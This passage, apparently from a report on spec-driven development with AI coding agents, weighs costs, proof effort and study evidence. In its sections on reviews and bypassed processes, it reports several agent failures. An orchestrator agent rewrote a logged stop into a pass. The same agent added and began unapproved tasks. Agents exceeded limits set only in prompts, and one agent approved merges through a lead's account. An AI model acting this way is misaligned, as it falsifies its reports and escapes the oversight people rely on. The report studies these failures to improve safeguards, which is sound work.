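- The bank changes its rules ten times in the first year, and each change takes eight hours to decide and review. Repairing the proof each time takes a person 40 hours or an agent $300 worth of tokens.

| Work in the first year | Without agents | With agents |
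|---|---|---|
| Write the contract | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Review the contract | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Write the code | $4,000 | $500 |
| Prove the code | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Decide and review ten changes | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Repair the proof after the changes | $40,000 | $3,000 |
| **Total** | **$161,000** | **$25,500** |

Writing and reviewing the contract and its changes costs $17,000 with or without agents. That is 11% of the total cost without agents and 67% with them.

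The figures may be too favourable to agents. A proof with the same ratio of proof lines to code lines as seL4's would have about 11,500 lines. At the pace of Paraskevopoulou's agent, writing it would take about 180 hours. If an engineer had to guide the agent the whole time, the proof would cost $21,000, more than all the work on the contract.

The 30 hours of review may also be too few. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw, so the bank might want a second group of reviewers or a set of deliberately wrong programs to test the contract. Both would mostly require more of people's time.

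Reading the code would be much cheaper. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the whole module in two and a half hours, for $250. For a module this small, the method is worth its cost only if it prevents mistakes that a reviewer would miss.

### Whether the software has fewer defects

Prevented mistakes are hard to count. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) points out that when engineers fix a bug in time, the failure never happens, so there is hardly anything to measure. Claims about specifications also tend to combine fewer defects, faster delivery and better review, although a team can gain one without the others. If writing a specification makes the bank define what counts as a day, it may prevent a bug but delay the release, and leave reviewers no better at spotting wrong code.

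The clearest controlled result concerns agents that do more than they were asked. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless tasks. In each pair, one prompt ended by stating what the agent was and wasn't authorised to do, and the other left this out. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, went beyond the request in 17.1% of the runs without the statement and none of the runs with it.

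This is good evidence that stating limits can help, at least with that model. But it doesn't test a full specification-first workflow, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent may only be matching the text it is given. The pilot also doesn't show what happens when the specification's writer fails to anticipate something the agent might do.

Hill's study, the largest in the field, covers 88,052 pull requests. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identifies spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or a structured list of requirements in the description. These signs show that somebody documented the change, but not that anyone approved a specification before an agent wrote the code.

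Other differences between the pull requests could affect the results, so even with so many of them, a difference in outcomes between documented and undocumented changes wouldn't show that the documentation caused it. Teams that document their changes may have more experienced engineers, which would make specifications look more effective than they are. They may also write more documentation for difficult changes, which would make specifications look less effective.

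Agarwal and colleagues list four other studies, all small. One covered four projects, one covered a course with 14 students, and in the other two, researchers tested frameworks on their own systems.

Case studies show that writing a specification can expose mistakes early. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes work on a blockchain rule meant to ensure that users can pay their transaction fees. The company started modelling the rule in a proof assistant while the rule existed only as a document, and found a bug in the design within a few weeks. Nobody had written any code based on the faulty design, so it was easy to correct. The proof about the model took four person-weeks in July 2025, and the company later proved that the C++ function matched the model. But this is the company's own account, and an ordinary design review might also have found the bug.

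Abdo and Brom cite a larger case by Abenhaim, in which an agent restructured part of a 717,725-line TypeScript program. The agent revised its specification in 14 rounds by comparing it with the existing code, then checked the new code against the specification in 17 rounds. The process fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program. Without a comparison, we cannot tell how many of these defects an agent working from a short prompt would have introduced, or how many its own tests would have caught.

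Agents can also use formal methods to find bugs without anyone approving a specification. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a set of developer tools in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. This takes very little effort, but it doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

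### Whether delivery is faster

Makers of spec-driven tools claim their products speed up delivery. Agarwal and colleagues found that the evidence for these claims rarely comes from outside the makers' own projects. The practitioners they studied reported that agents were more reliable but that planning and review took more effort.

The speed-ups that Paraskevopoulou and Lean FRO report are for writing proofs, so they don't contradict this. A team that adds a proof where it had none will deliver more slowly, even if an agent writes the proof in a week.

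How a team organises its agents can greatly affect cost. Abdo and Brom describe a study by Dhruv and colleagues of scientific software, in which experts wrote the specification and plan, and people approved every stage. One agent wrote the code and another reviewed it, and a program limited how many times they could repeat this. The pair finished about as many files as a more elaborate team of agents, at about a third of the cost per file. When the limits were only in the prompt, agents ignored some of them, and one pair went through 67 rounds when the limit was 30. Dhruv and colleagues compared ways of organising agents, so their results don't show how much time the specifications themselves saved or added.

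### Whether reviewers catch more

Abdo and Brom's study examines whether the checks in a spec-driven workflow worked as intended. It covers nine features in seven projects from September to the end of October 2026. The projects ranged from a Fortran solver to books, and one was the research paper itself. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and ran all the projects. Claude Code, under their direction, analysed logs it had written itself.

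In this workflow, a person approves each document before the next stage begins. One agent reviews the documents against a fixed list of defects. Another carries out the tasks and may change only the files listed for each one. A third, the orchestrator, assigns the tasks and compares the project's files before and after each group of tasks. If it finds a change to a file not listed for any of those tasks, it is supposed to stop.

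On its first review of each of the 20 documents, the reviewing agent reported a defect serious enough to block progress in 15. Those 15 included every specification and every task list. The most common problems were technical claims without evidence, subjective acceptance criteria, and checks that nobody could run as written. People would probably want to know about these problems before approving a document.

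But the reviewer may also have reported defects too readily. Its instructions described "no defect found" as the usual answer, yet it gave that answer in only five of 111 reports. Nobody had an independent list of the real defects, so Abdo and Brom can't say how many of its findings were right or how many defects it missed.

The reviews used at least 11.7 million tokens, less than a fifth of them on specifications and about three-quarters on plans and task lists. In the three projects with transcripts, the reviewer used about half of its tokens to re-review documents in which it had reported no defects serious enough to block progress the previous time. It reported such defects in six of those 30 repeat reviews.

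The checks on changed files were less reliable. The orchestrator reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, six of them caused by a cloud file-syncing program. In only four cases did it stop work because of the check. In another case, it recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original record survived. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes in checks that the orchestrator had passed.

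The agent that carried out the tasks mostly kept to its listed files, but the study can't show whether the lists were the reason, because every project had them.

Some problems got through even after the reviewing agent had noticed them. In one project, the orchestrator asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter. It took an unclear answer as consent and added four tasks to a list that people had already approved. The reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks. The orchestrator edited them and started the work within two minutes, without asking anyone. The authors later had the work undone. A build gate outside the orchestrator's control could have blocked the new tasks until a person approved them.

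The study provides little evidence about whether people themselves catch more mistakes when they have a specification. The small TiCoder study provides more direct evidence. Developers judged code far more accurately with the tool, but they answered questions about examples instead of reading a specification.

### Outdated specifications and urgent fixes

A specification that nobody updates can be worse than none. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, in which agents had an instruction file that no longer matched the code. When no other instruction corrected the file, the agents followed it in 90.1% of their choices.

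Suppose a card network fails on a Friday night, and a bank raises its withdrawal limit from 500 to 1,000 so customers can get cash. An engineer changes the limit in the code but not in the specification. On Monday, an agent working on another task reads the specification, assumes the new limit is a mistake and changes it back.

If the specification is formal and the bank checks it on every build, the Friday change can't go through unnoticed, because the proof fails. The engineer then has to either get the new limit approved in the middle of the night or switch off the check. Switching it off solves the immediate problem but leaves every other change unchecked until somebody switches it back on.

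People bypass their own processes even without an emergency. In one of their projects, Abdo and Brom edited files directly while agents were working on them, even though the specification allowed changes only through tasks. They also cite a study of a fintech startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change. Of the 263 merges after the rule took effect, 71 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account.

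Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners use spec-driven development selectively, mostly for new features. Skipping it for small fixes saves time, but each fix can leave the specification a little more out of date. Practitioners also said they checked code against the specification mainly when they finished a change, so later differences could go unnoticed. Many specifications also include implementation detail, which makes them more likely to go out of date.

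In an emergency, the bank could let one person approve a temporary change to the limit, with an expiry date. The build would check the code against the temporary contract, and the usual reviewers would decide on Monday whether to keep the change. This would take a few minutes longer than editing only the code, but the next agent would see the right limit.

The effort needed to keep a proof up to date depends on the kind of change. Klein and colleagues reported that a new seL4 operation that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. A larger set of changes, including new ways of managing memory, took several person-months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to prove. Agents should reduce the proof effort in both cases, but large changes also require people to reconsider more of the specification.

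### When the method pays

For the withdrawal module, a contract and proof would add an estimated first-year cost of at most about $25,000 to having an agent write the code. If a serious mistake in the module would cost the bank $1 million, the method pays for itself by reducing the yearly chance of such a mistake by 2.5 percentage points. If the worst likely mistake would cost $20,000, the method wouldn't pay for itself even if it prevented one every year.

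Bernardi and colleagues describe a fault in England's breast cancer screening programme that left some women without an invitation to their final routine screening and may have shortened the lives of an estimated 135 to 270 of them. The fault arose because the computer system defined age differently from the national service specifications. An age rule is short, and people who run a screening programme can judge it without reading code. Checking the system against the agreed rule could have exposed the mismatch, if somebody had settled exactly what the rule meant.

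The method also works best when the rules rarely change. If the bank changed its withdrawal rules 100 times in the first year instead of 10, the estimated cost would rise from $25,500 to $124,500, mostly for people's time.

Public standards are often stable, and many organisations can share the cost of specifying them. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows its published standard, RFC 1950. The standard dates from 1996, and millions of programs rely on the format. A good formal version of such a standard could serve many programs for years.

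A specification is more useful when it is much shorter than the code. AWS's rule for matching file names is short, for example, and engineers could make the program faster without asking anyone to approve the rule again. Bernardi and colleagues give another example, in which Airbus used CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, to improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%.

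Tolmach and Klaus note that a formal model is useful even without a full proof, so a bank that can't justify a proof might still write the withdrawal contract and check the code with generated tests. The bank would do better to read what the agent has written for the page that advertises its new savings account, because the wording changes every week and mistakes are easy to see and correct.
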